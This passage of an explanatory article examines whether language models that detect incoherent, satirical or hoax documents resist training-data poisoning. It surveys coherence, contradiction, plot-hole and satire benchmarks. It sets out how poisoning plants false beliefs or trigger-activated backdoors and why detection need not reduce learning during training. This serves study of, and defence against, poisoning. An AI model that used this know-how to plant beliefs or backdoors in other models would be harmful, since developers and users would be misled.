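# Can language models detect incoherent documents, and does that make them harder to poison?

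## What it means to detect a bad document and to resist it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, much of it scraped from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so anyone can attempt data poisoning, which means adding documents to the training data to change what a model learns or does. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes one cheap method. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. NIST adds that poisoned documents may be very difficult to find in a large training corpus.

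When a user asks, the same models can often detect that a text contradicts itself, is a joke or describes something impossible. This skill would make a model harder to poison if it also led the model to learn little from bad documents during training. Whether it does depends first of all on how training works.

### Training, loss and surprise

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to "your" and "that". To write text, the program picks a token, appends it and repeats the process.

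Poison can enter a model during pretraining or finetuning. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text. At each position, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the stored numbers that make up the network, to make that token slightly more probable. The model learns grammar, arithmetic and who wrote which novels this way. Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. To turn a raw model into an assistant, developers commonly finetune it on instructions paired with good responses, training it to predict only the responses. They can also finetune on plain articles exactly as in pretraining, which is how many researchers plant false facts in models.

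The loss is the measure of how badly a prediction went. For a token to which the model gave probability *p*, it is −log *p*. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the usual name for the quantity is surprisal. Suppose a model reads "The dog buried the bone" and, after the first word, gives the tokens these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/64 | 6 bits |
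| buried | 1/128 | 7 bits |
| the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| bone | 1/4 | 2 bits |

The total is 16 bits, an average of 4 per token. If the sentence ends in "senator" instead, with probability 1/1024, that word accounts for 10 bits, and the total rises to 24 and the average to 6.

Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so it is 16 for the bone and 64 for the senator. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets it in the usual way, as an effective number of choices. A perplexity of 16 means the model predicted about as well as if it had been picking evenly among 16 tokens at every step.

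The senator's extra 8 bits would raise the average loss of a 1,000-token document from 4 bits per token to 4.008, and its perplexity from 16 to about 16.1. A document built around one false sentence can therefore have an ordinary overall loss, even if the sentence itself is very surprising.

### Activations and probes

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a text. They are new for each text, whereas the weights change only when somebody trains the model. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes the activations but not the weights. So when a user pastes a hoax into a chat window and asks whether it is genuine, the model may detect the hoax, but it learns nothing lasting from it. Training on the hoax does change the weights, but nobody asks the model whether the hoax is genuine.

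A linear probe tests whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones, without asking the model. A researcher collects statements labelled true and false, runs the model on each, and saves the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, as a list of numbers *h*. The researcher then fits a set of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* so that *w*·*h* + *b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones, and tests the probe on statements not used in the fitting. In the set-up of *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), the probe reads the activations at the token position where the model produces its yes-or-no answer, though possibly at an earlier layer, and its result can differ from that answer.

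Researchers deliberately keep probes simple because, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, a more complex classifier may learn to compute a property that the network never uses. Even a linear probe doesn't rule this out, and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks. The first trains the probe on random labels to see how much of its accuracy comes from memorising words. The second removes the direction *w* from the activations and measures whether the model's behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the information was present but the model wasn't using it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also urge caution about what researchers conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. Whether a model uses the information matters a great deal for poisoning.

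### Coherent, plausible, true, and meant as true

A document can be bad in several ways. It is coherent if its parts fit together, even if what it says is false. It is plausible if its claims are likely given what is generally known about the world. Whether it is true is a separate question, since a coherent and plausible document can still be false. Its author also may or may not intend readers to take it literally.

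Four invented documents show how these properties separate:

- A prankster writes a sober newspaper article about a Viking anchor found in a village pond.
- A web scraper produces a page in which the melting point of copper, a bus timetable and half a recipe run into one another, all of it correct.
- A satirical site announces that the council has moved Monday to the weekend.
- A local paper reports, accurately, that a retired electrician has won the lottery jackpot twice in a month.

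| Document | Coherent | Plausible | True | Meant as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viking anchor hoax | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Scrambled page | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Monday satire | yes | no | no | no |
| Lottery report | yes | no | yes | yes |

A detector of incoherence would discard the scrambled page, which contains nothing false, and accept the hoax. Detecting implausibility instead would catch the satire, but it would also flag the electrician example. The hoax is hard to detect because nothing inside the article shows that it is false. A model trained on no other text about the pond can judge the article only by its plausibility, and the article is plausible. The four properties also can't separate lies from errors, because an honest mistake in an old encyclopaedia would have the same row in the table as the hoax. That may not matter much to someone worried about which false claims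 a model learns.

### Planting a belief and planting a backdoor

Attackers can want different things from a poisoned model. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) use the term belief manipulation for attacks that make a model state a falsehood, such as that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile, or prefer one brand of printer to another. The change affects every user who raises the subject. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) specifies that the attacker also wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Ordinary testing will then miss the backdoor.

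The two aims need separate definitions of resistance. For false beliefs, we compare the model before and after training on the poisoned documents. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the poisoned model gives the false answer a higher probability than the correct one. This test is clear but shallow, because a model might repeat a sentence and ignore it everywhere else. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) use stricter criteria for belief. The model should apply the claim in tasks that only indirectly involve it, keep to it when challenged, and have activations for it that resemble those for true statements. A model has internalised a training document if it treats the content as true when it later answers related questions. A model resists false beliefs if training on the poisoned documents changes these measures little.

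Researchers measure a backdoor's effect by comparing the same model's behaviour with and without the trigger. For backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, the AI company Anthropic judged an attack more successful the more the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. Zhang and colleagues instead call a response gibberish when its perplexity under a separate judge model exceeds 100, which means roughly that the average token had a probability below 1%. A model is resistant if the perplexity gap between responses with and without the trigger stays small after training on a given number of poisoned documents.

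Both definitions need a baseline. A model that learned nothing from any document would score perfectly on resistance and be useless. Developers want a model that learns little from poisoned documents but still learns readily from good ones, including surprising ones. Suppose training raises the probability a model assigns to a planted falsehood from 0.05 to 0.30. This looks like resistance if the probability of equally unfamiliar truths rises from 0.05 to 0.90 after the same amount of training, but like slow learning if it also reaches only 0.30.

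What there is to detect also depends on the attacker's aim. A document that plants a belief has to assert or assume something false, but one that plants a backdoor may assert nothing, which leaves a probe for truth little to detect. The backdoor document might be a trigger followed by random tokens, which is obviously incoherent, or a fluent conversation in which a harmful request ends with the trigger and the assistant complies.

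### The inference from detection to resistance

Spelled out, the tempting argument runs as follows.

1. Models can detect bad documents.
2. The signal that makes detection possible is present in a model while it trains on those documents.
3. Training uses the signal to learn less from them.
4. So a model that is better at detection is harder to poison.

Whether a model can detect a bad document has to be tested, and the answer may well differ between incoherence, satire and quiet falsehood. Even a model that can detect a bad document will not necessarily resist it in training. A question such as "does this article contradict itself?" is part of the prompt and shapes the activations that follow. Training text comes without such a question, so a model may never compute what it could have computed on request. Models also have to learn detection, and at the start of pretraining a model can barely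 continue a sentence. Zhang and colleagues scatter their poison at random through the training data, so some of it arrives while the model is still very bad at judging any text.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that training uses the signal. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on whether the text is true or what its author intended. Its immediate effect works against the hoped-for resistance, because surprising text produces a larger update, other things equal. The model computes a raw score for each token before converting the scores to probabilities, and the update training makes to the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is that token's probability. In the earlier example, 1 − *p* is 0.75 for "bone" and 0.999 for "senator".

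The claim could still be true without anybody designing for it. Training on the satire about Monday can make "Monday is part of the weekend" more probable everywhere, or only in texts with the marks of satire. Either change lowers the loss on that article. If the activations already carry a strong satire signal, the narrower change may be easier, and it also interferes less with predicting serious text about Mondays. The model would then have learned what such articles are like without internalising their content. The hoax about the anchor has no comparable signal that would let training limit the change in this way. Finding the signal with a probe doesn't show how often training makes the narrower change, which has to be tested empirically.

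### What "better detection predicts more resistance" could mean

The conclusion is still ambiguous, because "predicts" can refer to a comparison across documents, models or interventions.

The link between detection and resistance can be tested across documents or across models. In the first test, a researcher scores many documents by how strongly one model flags them, trains the model on them, and checks whether it learned less from the flagged ones. In the second, the researcher uses the same documents with several models and checks whether the models that flag them most reliably also change least. The two tests can give opposite answers. In a made-up example, a weak model flags 60% of a set of false documents, and training moves its beliefs by 0.2 on the claims in flagged documents and by 0.4 on the rest. A stronger model flags 90%, and its beliefs move by 0.5 and 0.8. Flagged documents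 have less effect within each model, but the average shift is 0.28 for the weak model and 0.53 for the strong one, so the better detector is easier to poison. This could happen in practice, since the general ability that helps a model spot a falsehood may also help it learn from fewer examples.

In an intervention, the researcher keeps the claim fixed but changes the document, for instance by adding a contradiction or a label that says the text is false, and checks whether the model learns the claim less well. This comes closest to a test of cause and effect. But an added contradiction may dilute the false claim or state the correct one next to it, as well as making the document easier to flag.

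A company that hopes its next model will be harder to poison simply because it is more capable needs the comparison across models to hold. None of the comparisons has to hold if the company plans to use a model to screen data before training, because a filter only needs to tell which documents are bad, however much the model would have learned from them.

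## Can models tell when a document does not hang together?

Incoherence is the easiest flaw to test for in a controlled way, because researchers can damage a good document themselves and know exactly where the damage is. Most of the tests below do this. They differ mainly in how far a reader has to look to find the problem, which may be in the next sentence, at the other end of a story or in a different article.

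### Shuffled sentences

One of the oldest tests shuffles the sentences of a text. Take an invented example:

- A. Marta opened the bakery at six.
- B. She lit the oven.
- C. She swept the front step.
- D. By seven the first loaves were out.

In the easier version, a model is given a document and a shuffled copy and must pick the original. *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling* (2021) put other coherence tests in the same form, for instance by pairing a short story with a copy that has an implausible ending. Random guessing scores 50% on such pairs. Spotting an incoherent document is easier in these tests than in training, where a model never gets a clean copy for comparison.

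In the harder version, the model has to restore the original order, which is difficult to score because more than one order can make sense. If a story works as well in the order A–C–B–D as in A–B–C–D, an exact-match check would still mark the first wrong. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoid this problem by scrambling fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one correct order. Their scoring is reliable, but reordering four characters is a very different task from reordering a document.

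A model can also do well on shuffled text without relying on its order, at least when the text is in its prompt. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of models' written reasoning on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science. Models could still extract the right answer almost as often as before.

### Intruder sentences

In *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021) took short passages from Wikipedia and CNN and replaced one sentence in about half of them with a sentence from another article. One passage introduces Mark Ferguson, an Irish handballer, continues with "It is a twelve time Asian Champion", and then goes back to his university team. The model has to decide whether a sentence has been replaced and, if so, which one.

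Always answering "no intruder" would be right 57.3% of the time on the Wikipedia passages. Crowdworkers scored 66.6%, and the best model, ALBERT-xxLarge, scored 81.7% after finetuning on the task. That score is dated, because ALBERT belongs to an older family of models that process text but don't generate it. The news passages were easier. ALBERT scored 96.9% on them, and one of the paper's authors, who labelled 100 of them, scored 74%. Every passage had between three and eight sentences, so the test doesn't measure how well models do on longer documents.

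To keep models from passing just by spotting words from the wrong topic, Shen and colleagues drew each intruder from one of the ten most similar articles. They then checked that topic words and style alone were not enough. A classifier that used only the average of the word embeddings, with no information about order, did no better than always answering "no intruder". Another model, which saw each sentence without its passage and so could use only the sentence's own style and content, also scored within a point of that baseline.

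Two other shortcuts did matter. When the researchers trained ALBERT on news and tested it on Wikipedia, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 66.6%, so much of what it had learned was specific to one kind of text. ALBERT had also read Wikipedia in pretraining, and it seems to have relied on memory. Among the passages on which all five crowdworkers agreed, it caught 181 intruders that they missed, and 97% of those required fact-checking. Such knowledge would help it detect a falsehood about a famous person, but not a hoax about a village pond that no other text mentions.

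Shen and colleagues also edited the intruder sentences to make them stand out more. Wrong pronouns were much easier to notice than bad inferences. Changing "he" to "she" raised ALBERT's F1 score for finding the intruder from 74.0 to 99.4. F1 combines the share of intruders a model finds with the share of sentences it flags that really are intruders. Changing "but" to "and therefore" lowered the score slightly, from 83.5 to 81.9, and people mostly overlooked the changed conjunctions too.

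### Self-contradictions in longer documents

An intruder sentence usually clashes with its neighbours, but in a self-contradiction each sentence can read well alone, and the problem appears only when a reader compares two of them. *CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) contains 449 news reports, stories and Wikipedia articles with one planted contradiction each, and 442 documents with none. In one example, an article gives the age range of a group of kidney donors as 20 to 45, then gives one donor's age as 70.

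GPT-4 wrote the contradicting statements, a filter discarded any edit that noticeably raised the document's perplexity, and human annotators then confirmed the remaining contradictions. The contradictions in the benchmark therefore barely affect a document's average loss, so a model has to detect them in some other way.

GPT-4's results depended heavily on the question:

- Asked only whether a document contradicted itself, it flagged 8% of the contradictory documents, for an overall accuracy of 53.8%.
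- Asked for a verdict with supporting quotations, it flagged 39% of them.
- Told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, it included the planted one 70.2% of the time. Random choice would have managed 16%.

The documents and the model were the same each time. GPT-4 could evidently find many contradictions that it didn't report when asked a plain yes-or-no question, so we should be cautious about assuming that it detects them when nobody asks.

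People also did poorly. In a sample of 150 documents, half of them contradictory, human readers flagged the contradiction and quoted the right sentence in 26.7% of the contradictory documents, compared with 34.7% for GPT-4. The readers may have lost track of details. The annotators who confirmed the contradictions had an easier job because they saw the relevant sentences highlighted.

Newer models seem to do better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent result, a balanced accuracy of 77.1% for the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on contradictory texts and the accuracy on consistent ones. The test combined ContraDoc with a set of step-by-step reasoning problems, so the figure is not a score for ContraDoc alone. The human readers in the 150-document sample had a balanced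 accuracy of about 61%.

The 77.1% figure may understate what gpt-6-sol can do, since the prompt asked for only a verdict and a probability, with no explanation. The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to when it was wrong. Averaged over this and four other kinds of error, it gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 88% of all its verdicts and 69% of its wrong ones.

When a model correctly says that a document is inconsistent, that is weak evidence that it has found the inconsistency. In *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore also score the sentences that the model quotes in support. They check whether the quoted sentences include the right one and count how many are relevant, because a model could always include the right one by quoting the whole document.

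ContraDoc still leaves a possible shortcut. People wrote most of each document and GPT-4 wrote the planted sentence, so a model might pick out that sentence by its style. A model that did this would get credit, because Li and colleagues don't require it to name the sentence that the planted one contradicts. Some of the consistent documents also contain GPT-4's edits, which makes the shortcut less useful for answering the yes-or-no question, but not when the model is asked for five sentences.

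Document length made little difference to GPT-4, which picked out the planted sentence in 64% of documents of up to 500 tokens and in 68% of those with 1,500 to 2,200. Distance between the contradictory statements didn't seem to hurt either. GPT-4 found 89% of contradictions between statements more than four sentences apart, but only 51% of those within a single sentence. Li and colleagues attribute this to the kind of contradiction rather than the distance. GPT-4 found 88% of clashing numbers but only half of the clashing emotions, such as a rescue team that searches for a missing boy "happily", and the kinds were not spread evenly over the documents.

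### Plot holes in stories

In one fairy tale, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, summarised the story, it left out the brothers, so its summary has a sleeping dragon chasing the prince.

Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, who report this case, built a test of such plot holes in four steps:

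1. They divided a human-written story into three acts.
2. They picked a fact from the first act that mattered moderately to the plot.
3. They had a model rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false.
4. They joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

At least three people then checked each result, and about 70% of the stories passed. The final set has 207 flawed stories and 207 originals, with an average length of 731 words.

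| | Accuracy, short stories | Accuracy, long stories |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no plot hole" | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o (asked to reason first) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| o1 (medium reasoning effort) | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| English undergraduates | 0.76 | not tested |

The long stories average 2,703 words, and here length clearly hurt performance. On a stricter score that also requires the model to locate the error, the best model for long stories, o1, reached 0.53, while always answering that there is no plot hole scores 0.51. One reason may be the number of sentence pairs that might clash, which rises from 780 in a story of 40 sentences to 11,175 in one of 150. ContraDoc's longest documents are shorter than these stories, and many of its contradictions are more obvious, which could explain why length mattered so little there. All of these models date from 2024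 or early 2025, so the scores in the table are out of date and can't show whether length still hurts the performance of models in late 2026.

Checking pairs of sentences wouldn't be enough. A smaller model trained to recognise contradictions between two sentences scored 0.53 on the short stories and almost zero when it had to locate the error. Sentences that clash in isolation often fit together in context, as when a character lies. Large models made similar mistakes, such as flagging bluffing as inconsistency and magic in fairy tales as an error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly reported a contradiction when a character who had promised not to try any suit more than once tried on several suits. People raised fewer false alarms but missed more real errors.

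False alarms would be a problem for anyone who wanted to screen training data. When Sclar and colleagues ran their best detector on unaltered, human-written stories, it reported plot holes in 14% of one collection and 31% of another. Some of those may be real, and others may be deliberate. *Lost in Stories* (2026) raises the same possibility about its own checker for long stories written by models. That checker labels every passage as either consistent or contradictory, and can't distinguish a surprise ending from a mistake. The paper also found that the models of early 2026 still made systematic errors when writing long stories, especially with facts and the order of events.

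Only the flawed stories contain lines that a model rewrote, so style could again help a model identify them. The researchers discarded stories with more than five changes, which limits this clue. The stricter score also helps, because the model being tested must find both the error and the passage it contradicts.

### Contradictions between articles

According to one Wikipedia article, François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. A table elsewhere on Wikipedia dates the creation of the title to 1492, the year of his birth. Neither page contradicts itself, so a reader can notice the problem only by finding both.

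Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE to find contradictions in Wikipedia. Given a fact, CLAIRE searches Wikipedia for passages that might conflict with it, reads them, and uses what it finds to search again. It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and the researchers confirmed 23 of those by hand. From this they estimate that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points. The true share could be higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions.

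The benchmark for CLAIRE contains 955 Wikipedia facts, about a third of them contradicted elsewhere. Unlike the planted errors in the other tests, the contradictions came from mistakes that Wikipedia's editors had made, and a model couldn't find them by looking for an out-of-place style. Using GPT-4o, CLAIRE reached an AUROC of 75.1%, which means it would give a random contradicted fact a higher suspicion score than a random consistent one about three times in four. A simpler system that searched once and then judged reached 73.0%. CLAIRE raised false alarms when it lacked context. It confused people with the same name, treated rounding differences as contradictions, and compared facts from different periods.

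Article length matters less here than the search. Giving CLAIRE more passages to read per search improved its results slightly, by no more than 3%. There is no human accuracy score to compare with the 75.1%, but eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with CLAIRE than with search tools they chose themselves.

This is probably the most relevant test for poisoning, because a well-written false article will contradict other articles rather than itself. It is also the test least like training, because CLAIRE puts the conflicting passages side by side in a prompt. A model that trains on the table of dukes will normally retain only a faint trace of the other article in its weights, if it has read it at all. A contradiction also doesn't show which side is false, and most contradictions in Wikipedia are not attacks, because it already contains millions of honest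 mistakes.

### Texts unlike the rest of a collection

Text anomaly detection looks for documents that differ from the others in a collection, without determining what is wrong with them. It usually starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a whole text so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A simple detector scores each text by its average distance to its nearest neighbours. Suppose that in a collection of customer emails, a complaint about a bill lies at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from its three nearest neighbours, which gives it a score of 0.2. A poem sent by accident lies at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and scores 0.9. The operator flags every text that scores above some threshold.

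*NLP-ADBench* (2024) compared 19 detection methods on eight datasets. Methods that first embedded the text and then ran a separate detector did better than methods that learned both steps together. OpenAI's embeddings did particularly well when combined with LUNAR, a detector that learns how to turn the distances between neighbours into a score instead of just averaging them.

What these detectors find depends on what the researchers count as an anomaly. Most of the datasets in *NLP-ADBench* come from classification tasks, where the labels record a text's category. Anomalies defined this way can have little to do with incoherence. In the Amazon and IMDb reviews used by an earlier benchmark, *ADBench* (2022), the anomalies are the negative reviews. A complaint such as "The strap broke on the second day and the seller kept my money" would count as an anomaly, even though it is coherent and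 may well be true.

The score can also miss incoherent documents. An email that gives two different dates for the same payment is incoherent, but its embedding will probably sit among those of other emails about payments. The score also depends on the collection, so the article about moving Monday to the weekend would stand out among council minutes but fit in on a satirical site.

### Coherence in a model's activations

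Detectors of this kind work only if the embedding reflects the damage. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the activations of a large language model reflect more of it. The researchers put each passage into a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, "considering its coherence and ordering of its ideas". They save the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, near the top of the network, without having it answer, and treat them as a point in space.

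They did this for thousands of ordinary human-written passages and for 500 passages that they had damaged in various ways, then measured the distance *s* between the two clouds of points. Two sets of ordinary passages also differ a little by chance, so they reported

*z* = (*s* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the distance between sets of ordinary passages. They did the same for other measures, including perplexity under GPT-2 (a small model from 2019) and MiniLM, a general-purpose embedding. As a control they paraphrased the passages without changing their meaning. A measure of coherence should respond more to damage than to a paraphrase.

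| Change to the passages | GPT-2 perplexity | MiniLM embedding | Activations of Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | −0.3 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction added | 1.1 | 0.0 | 84.3 |
| Sentences shuffled | 7.4 | −0.3 | 358 |
| Sentences from other documents mixed in | 35.9 | 62.5 | 1,082 |

The embedding responds strongly when sentences from elsewhere change the topic, but not when the passage contradicts itself or its sentences are in the wrong order. Shuffling sentences raises perplexity, but a contradiction raises GPT-2's perplexity no more than a paraphrase does, though it might well have a larger effect on a stronger model. The activations of Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model from 2026, distinguish every kind of damage from the paraphrases. Other models of similar size showed the same pattern, while some smaller ones missed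 the subtler kinds of damage.

So a large model can represent a contradiction that barely affects the loss of a weaker one. Earlier models represented contradictions less readily. Shen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on ALBERT's output without changing ALBERT's weights, which is close to probing. The classifier did no better than always answering "no intruder", although ALBERT's pretraining had included a task about the order of sentences.

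The signal may be weaker in training than in this result, where the prompt mentions coherence. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that mentioning coherence makes the activations more sensitive to incoherence in models that can follow the instruction.

The method also compares whole sets of passages, which is far easier than judging a single passage. Suppose contradictions moved the activations by only 0.3 standard deviations in some direction. A classifier using that direction would be right about 56% of the time on a single passage, but the average over 500 passages would shift by almost seven standard errors. A detector can therefore produce a large *z* and still be useless for picking out individual documents.

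The experiment also does not extend to whole documents, because its passages had at most 400 words. Researchers have read other properties of much longer texts from models' activations. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) examines how models keep track of which of two passages came first in Agatha Christie's novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. As a control, the researchers shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences. Any two passages in the shuffled book still have an order, so a model could track that order perfectly without detecting that the plot no longer made sense.

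## Satire, hoaxes and fiction

Satire, hoaxes and fiction are harder to detect than shuffled or self-contradictory text because their parts usually fit together. Their claims are false, and a reader has to work out what the author intended. A satirist expects readers to notice that the story is invented, a hoaxer hopes they won't, and a novelist never claims it happened.

*Adversarial Training for Satire Detection* (McHardy, Adel and Klinger, 2019) uses the example of a German satirical item reporting that YouTube and the music-rights society GEMA have settled their long dispute, and that Germans can watch every music video again as long as the audio is removed. The item doesn't contradict itself, and to see the joke a reader has to know that people watch music videos to hear the music.

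*Reverse-Engineering Satire* (2019), which describes a game for collecting pairs of satirical and serious headlines, notes that changing a single word often makes a satirical headline sound serious. For example, changing "name" to "fix" makes the invented headline "Mayor promises to name potholes by spring" sound like real news. Like the senator in the earlier example, such a word hardly changes the average loss of a whole article.

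### Learning the publisher instead of the satire

Training a satire classifier requires thousands of labelled articles, and reading them all takes a long time, so researchers have mostly labelled articles by source. Everything from The Onion counts as satire and everything from The New York Times as regular news. A classifier can then score well by recognising the publisher.

Satire datasets often contain cues that could let a classifier recognise an article's source rather than its satire. McHardy and colleagues collected 320,219 articles from four regular German-language news outlets and 9,643 from eleven satirical ones. In articles from the satirical site Der Postillon, the third most common word was "Postillon". Ozturk, Cekinel and Karagoz (2024), in *Make Satire Boring Again*, took all their Turkish satire from one site, Zaytung, and all their regular news from the Anadolu Agency. The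 two sources shared none of their ten most characteristic words. The agency's reports also dated only from 2022 and 2023, while the satire went back to 2014, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the period. An Arabic dataset in *Comparison of Multilingual and Bilingual Models for Satirical News Detection* (2024) has a similar weakness, since it combines 3,185 satirical articles with a separate collection of BBC news.

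McHardy and colleagues tried to remove the publisher's influence during training. Their network turns an article into a list of features, from which one classifier predicts whether it is satire and another predicts who published it. Both classifiers learn in the usual way, but the shared part of the network gets a modified update:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η* (∂*J*ₛ/∂*θ* − *λ* ∂*J*ₚ/∂*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the weights of the shared part, *η* for the step size, and *J*ₛ and *J*ₚ for the losses on satire and publisher. The minus sign before *λ* means the update makes satire easier to predict from the features and the publisher harder to predict. A larger *λ* puts more weight on hiding the publisher.

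| Training | F1, satire | F1, publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common class | 0 | 37.8 |
| No penalty for publisher information | 66.5 | 49.3 |
| *λ* = 0.2 | 66.0 | 39.5 |
| *λ* = 0.7 | 56.6 | 0 |

With *λ* = 0.2, the network lost most of what it had learned about publishers but still detected satire about as well as before. It also seemed to rely on different words. In one article, the original network gave most weight to "dpo", Der Postillon's parody of the news agency dpa, while the modified one ignored "dpo" and gave most weight to "series of murders". With *λ* = 0.7, satire detection got worse too, which suggests that some cues to satire are also cues to the publisher. The network was then assigning almost every article to one small site, so the zero in that row doesn't mean that all publisher information had gone.

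This is good evidence that a satire classifier can learn the publisher's habits, but weaker evidence that the remedy works. The researchers split the articles at random, so the same fifteen publishers appear in training and testing, and the test can't show how either network would do on an unfamiliar site. *SaRoCo* (2021) tested its models on Romanian articles from publishers that weren't in the training data. The models stayed below 73% accuracy, compared with 87% for people.

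Ozturk and colleagues instead had ChatGPT rewrite 200 satirical articles in plainer language, hoping to keep the satire but remove Zaytung's style. One original reports that NASA has ended its Mars programme because the rover's photos got fewer likes than a selfie by Cardi B. When told to remove the satirical elements, ChatGPT cut the selfie and the jokes about the camera but kept the claim that NASA had paused the programme after disappointing engagement on social media.

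The result is closer to a hoax than the original, because it keeps the false claim but loses most of the signs of a joke. Anyone who uses a model to summarise or rephrase web pages for training could accidentally make the same change.

### How well current models recognise satire

Hand-labelled data avoid some of these problems. *SeLeRoSa* (2025) contains 13,873 individually labelled Romanian sentences from satirical and factual news sites. It also replaces the names of people, places and organisations with generic tags, so a model can't simply learn which politicians satirists often mock.

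Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, tested recent models on these sentences. They also made versions that mix Romanian with English, German, French or Italian, and kept 391 that human annotators approved. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for satire and the F1 for factual sentences. The models had no training for the task unless marked otherwise in the table.

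| Model | Romanian | Mixed languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.9 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, finetuned on the task | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 61.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | 58.3 |

Gemma 4 did far better than Gemma 3, but the stronger GPT models did no better than the small ones. I would not read much into how the models rank in the last column, because the 391 sentences are variants of at most 50 originals.

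The low scores are probably due more to the task than to the models. A sentence such as "The minister thanked residents for their patience" could come from either kind of site, and without the rest of the article or the minister's name, there is little evidence of which.

The models often mistook factual sentences for satire. Gemma 3 mislabelled 76.3% of the factual Romanian sentences, and GPT-5 mini mislabelled between 26% and 30% of the mixed-language versions. A filter that relied on GPT-5 mini to judge each sentence would therefore discard more than a quarter of the factual ones.

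Models do much better with whole articles, at least when told that the articles are satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) asked models to identify the real event, person or habit behind a satirical article and to explain how the satire worked. They used 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from its Australian counterpart, the Betoota Advocate. One is about a woman who looks up from her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. That premise is plausible, so a check for unlikely claims would miss the satire.

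Four small open-weight models (7 to 8 billion parameters) averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5 for identifying the satire's target. They often restated the invented people and events as fact, even though they had been told the article was satire. On 100 of the Australian articles, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol 4.5 for identifying the target, and both scored above 4.9 for their explanations. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, gave these scores. In a check of 50 answers, its target scores broadly agreed with those of three human annotators but were somewhat lower.

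The prompt's wording affected the small models' results, as it had GPT-4's results on contradictions. When Gupta and colleagues asked separately what the narrator reports and what the author means, Llama 3.1 8B's explanation score on the Australian articles rose from 2.8 to 3.6. The GPT-5.6 models already scored close to the maximum.

Distinguishing satire from deliberate deception is a different task, because the claims may be false in both cases. Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2025), in *WISE*, trained small classifiers on 20,000 titles of Reddit posts, half of them satire and half misleading or manipulated content. The best reached 87.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But the two kinds of post may well come from different Reddit forums, so the classifiers could have learned to recognize the forum, much as others learned to recognize the publisher.

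### The invented disease bixonimania

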